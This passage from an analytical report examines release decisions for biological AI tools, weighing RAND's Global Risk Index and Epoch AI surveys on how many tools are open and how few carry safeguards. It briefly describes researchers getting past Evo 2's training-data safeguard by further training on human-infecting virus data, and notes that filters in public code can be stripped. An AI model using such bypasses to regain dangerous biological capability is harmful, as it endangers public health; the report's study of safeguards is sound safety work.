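If Google has one policy and the overlapping group around Sakana AI has another, the apparent evidence that the developer matters comes from only two decisions. Any difference between the two groups, including their attitudes to risk, business models and habits, would then fit the data equally well.

Google DeepMind's release decisions for its other biology systems vary a little more. Its reversal over AlphaFold 3's code suggests that academic pressure can change its decisions. The company has limited access to AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, to selected researchers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It would be more useful to find a university team that kept a biology system private after a worrying misuse test, or a case where Google released the code for a discovery system with a clear market. Either would help separate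 the effect of risk on release decisions from that of the developer's usual practice.

### Surveys of biological AI tools

Surveys of AI tools for biology cover many more cases. Most of these tools predict or design molecules, and few are automated discovery systems, so the surveys provide indirect evidence about releasing a scaffold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites survey findings that 61.5% of the high-performing tools with high misuse potential were fully open source, and that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

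The 61.5% figure comes from the Global Risk Index, which the research organisation RAND created with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, explains that the researchers gathered 1,131 tools, shortlisted 367 and assessed 57. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 received the highest rating, Red, so the figure represents eight of those 13 tools. If the 13 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 32% to 86%, but the researchers chose the 57 for variety, not at random.

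The Index's rating method probably also raises the percentage. Its overall score combines a tool's dangerous capabilities with its maturity and availability, so an open tool can receive a Red rating more easily than an equally capable restricted one. Suppose 20 tools have the same dangerous capabilities, and half are open. If the score puts eight of the open tools and five of the restricted ones in the Red group, 61.5% of that group will be open, even though the open tools are no more capable than the restricted ones.

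The direct comparison of capability with accessibility is more relevant to release decisions. Chan and colleagues report no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. If developers had generally restricted the more dangerous tools, accessibility should have fallen as capability rose. With 57 tools, though, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.26 to be statistically significant, so the survey could have missed a weak tendency toward caution.

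The figure of 3% probably comes from Epoch AI, which maintains databases of AI models. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had safeguards such as data filtering, refusals or access controls. They do not give the number 375, which may be the exact size of the database. They also reported that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards, which is some evidence that developers respond to risk.

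This does not contradict the Global Risk Index, because a developer can add safeguards to an open tool. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. But Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses. The model then gained a modest ability to identify immune-evading variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. People who could alter the system could get around this safeguard, as they could a sandbox in a downloaded scaffold.

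Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers a newer group of 1,196 models, including research agents. Only 3.2% had documented safeguards, and 2.5%, or about 30 models, had a documented risk assessment. Of those 30, 60% were large general-purpose language models, and the remaining dozen or so were more specialised. Epoch AI names Co-Scientist as one of the specialised systems whose developers assessed the risks before release. Google's caution about Co-Scientist was therefore unusual in the field, whatever its motive.

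Low rates of safeguards are hard to interpret without knowing how many models need them. A model that predicts whether a protein will dissolve may pose no serious danger, so its developers would have little reason to assess it for misuse. Epoch AI may also have missed some safeguards. A language model extracted most of the information from the papers, and people checked every entry that reported safeguards but fully reviewed only 72 models. These checks would catch wrongly recorded safeguards more reliably than overlooked ones.

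Combining the surveys would show whether the most dangerous tools have safeguards, but the public information does not allow this. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Global Risk Index does not name the tools it rated, and that Epoch AI removes details of safeguards from its public database. Both precautions are sensible, since a combined list would show attackers which dangerous tools lack safeguards. Epoch AI does share its data with researchers who have a legitimate interest, so a trusted team could make the comparison and publish only the totals.

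Epoch AI's data also suggest that how a model is released helps determine its safeguards. Among models with safeguards, 95% of the large general-purpose ones filter requests or answers during use, compared with 6% of the specialised biological ones. Companies usually host the general-purpose models, so they can run filters on their own servers. Most biological models come from universities, and 58% of all the models surveyed have public code for running them, from which a user could remove a filter. Developers who have already decided to publish may therefore choose safeguards that fit an open release. This makes a hosted filter weak evidence that the developer chose hosting out of concern about misuse.
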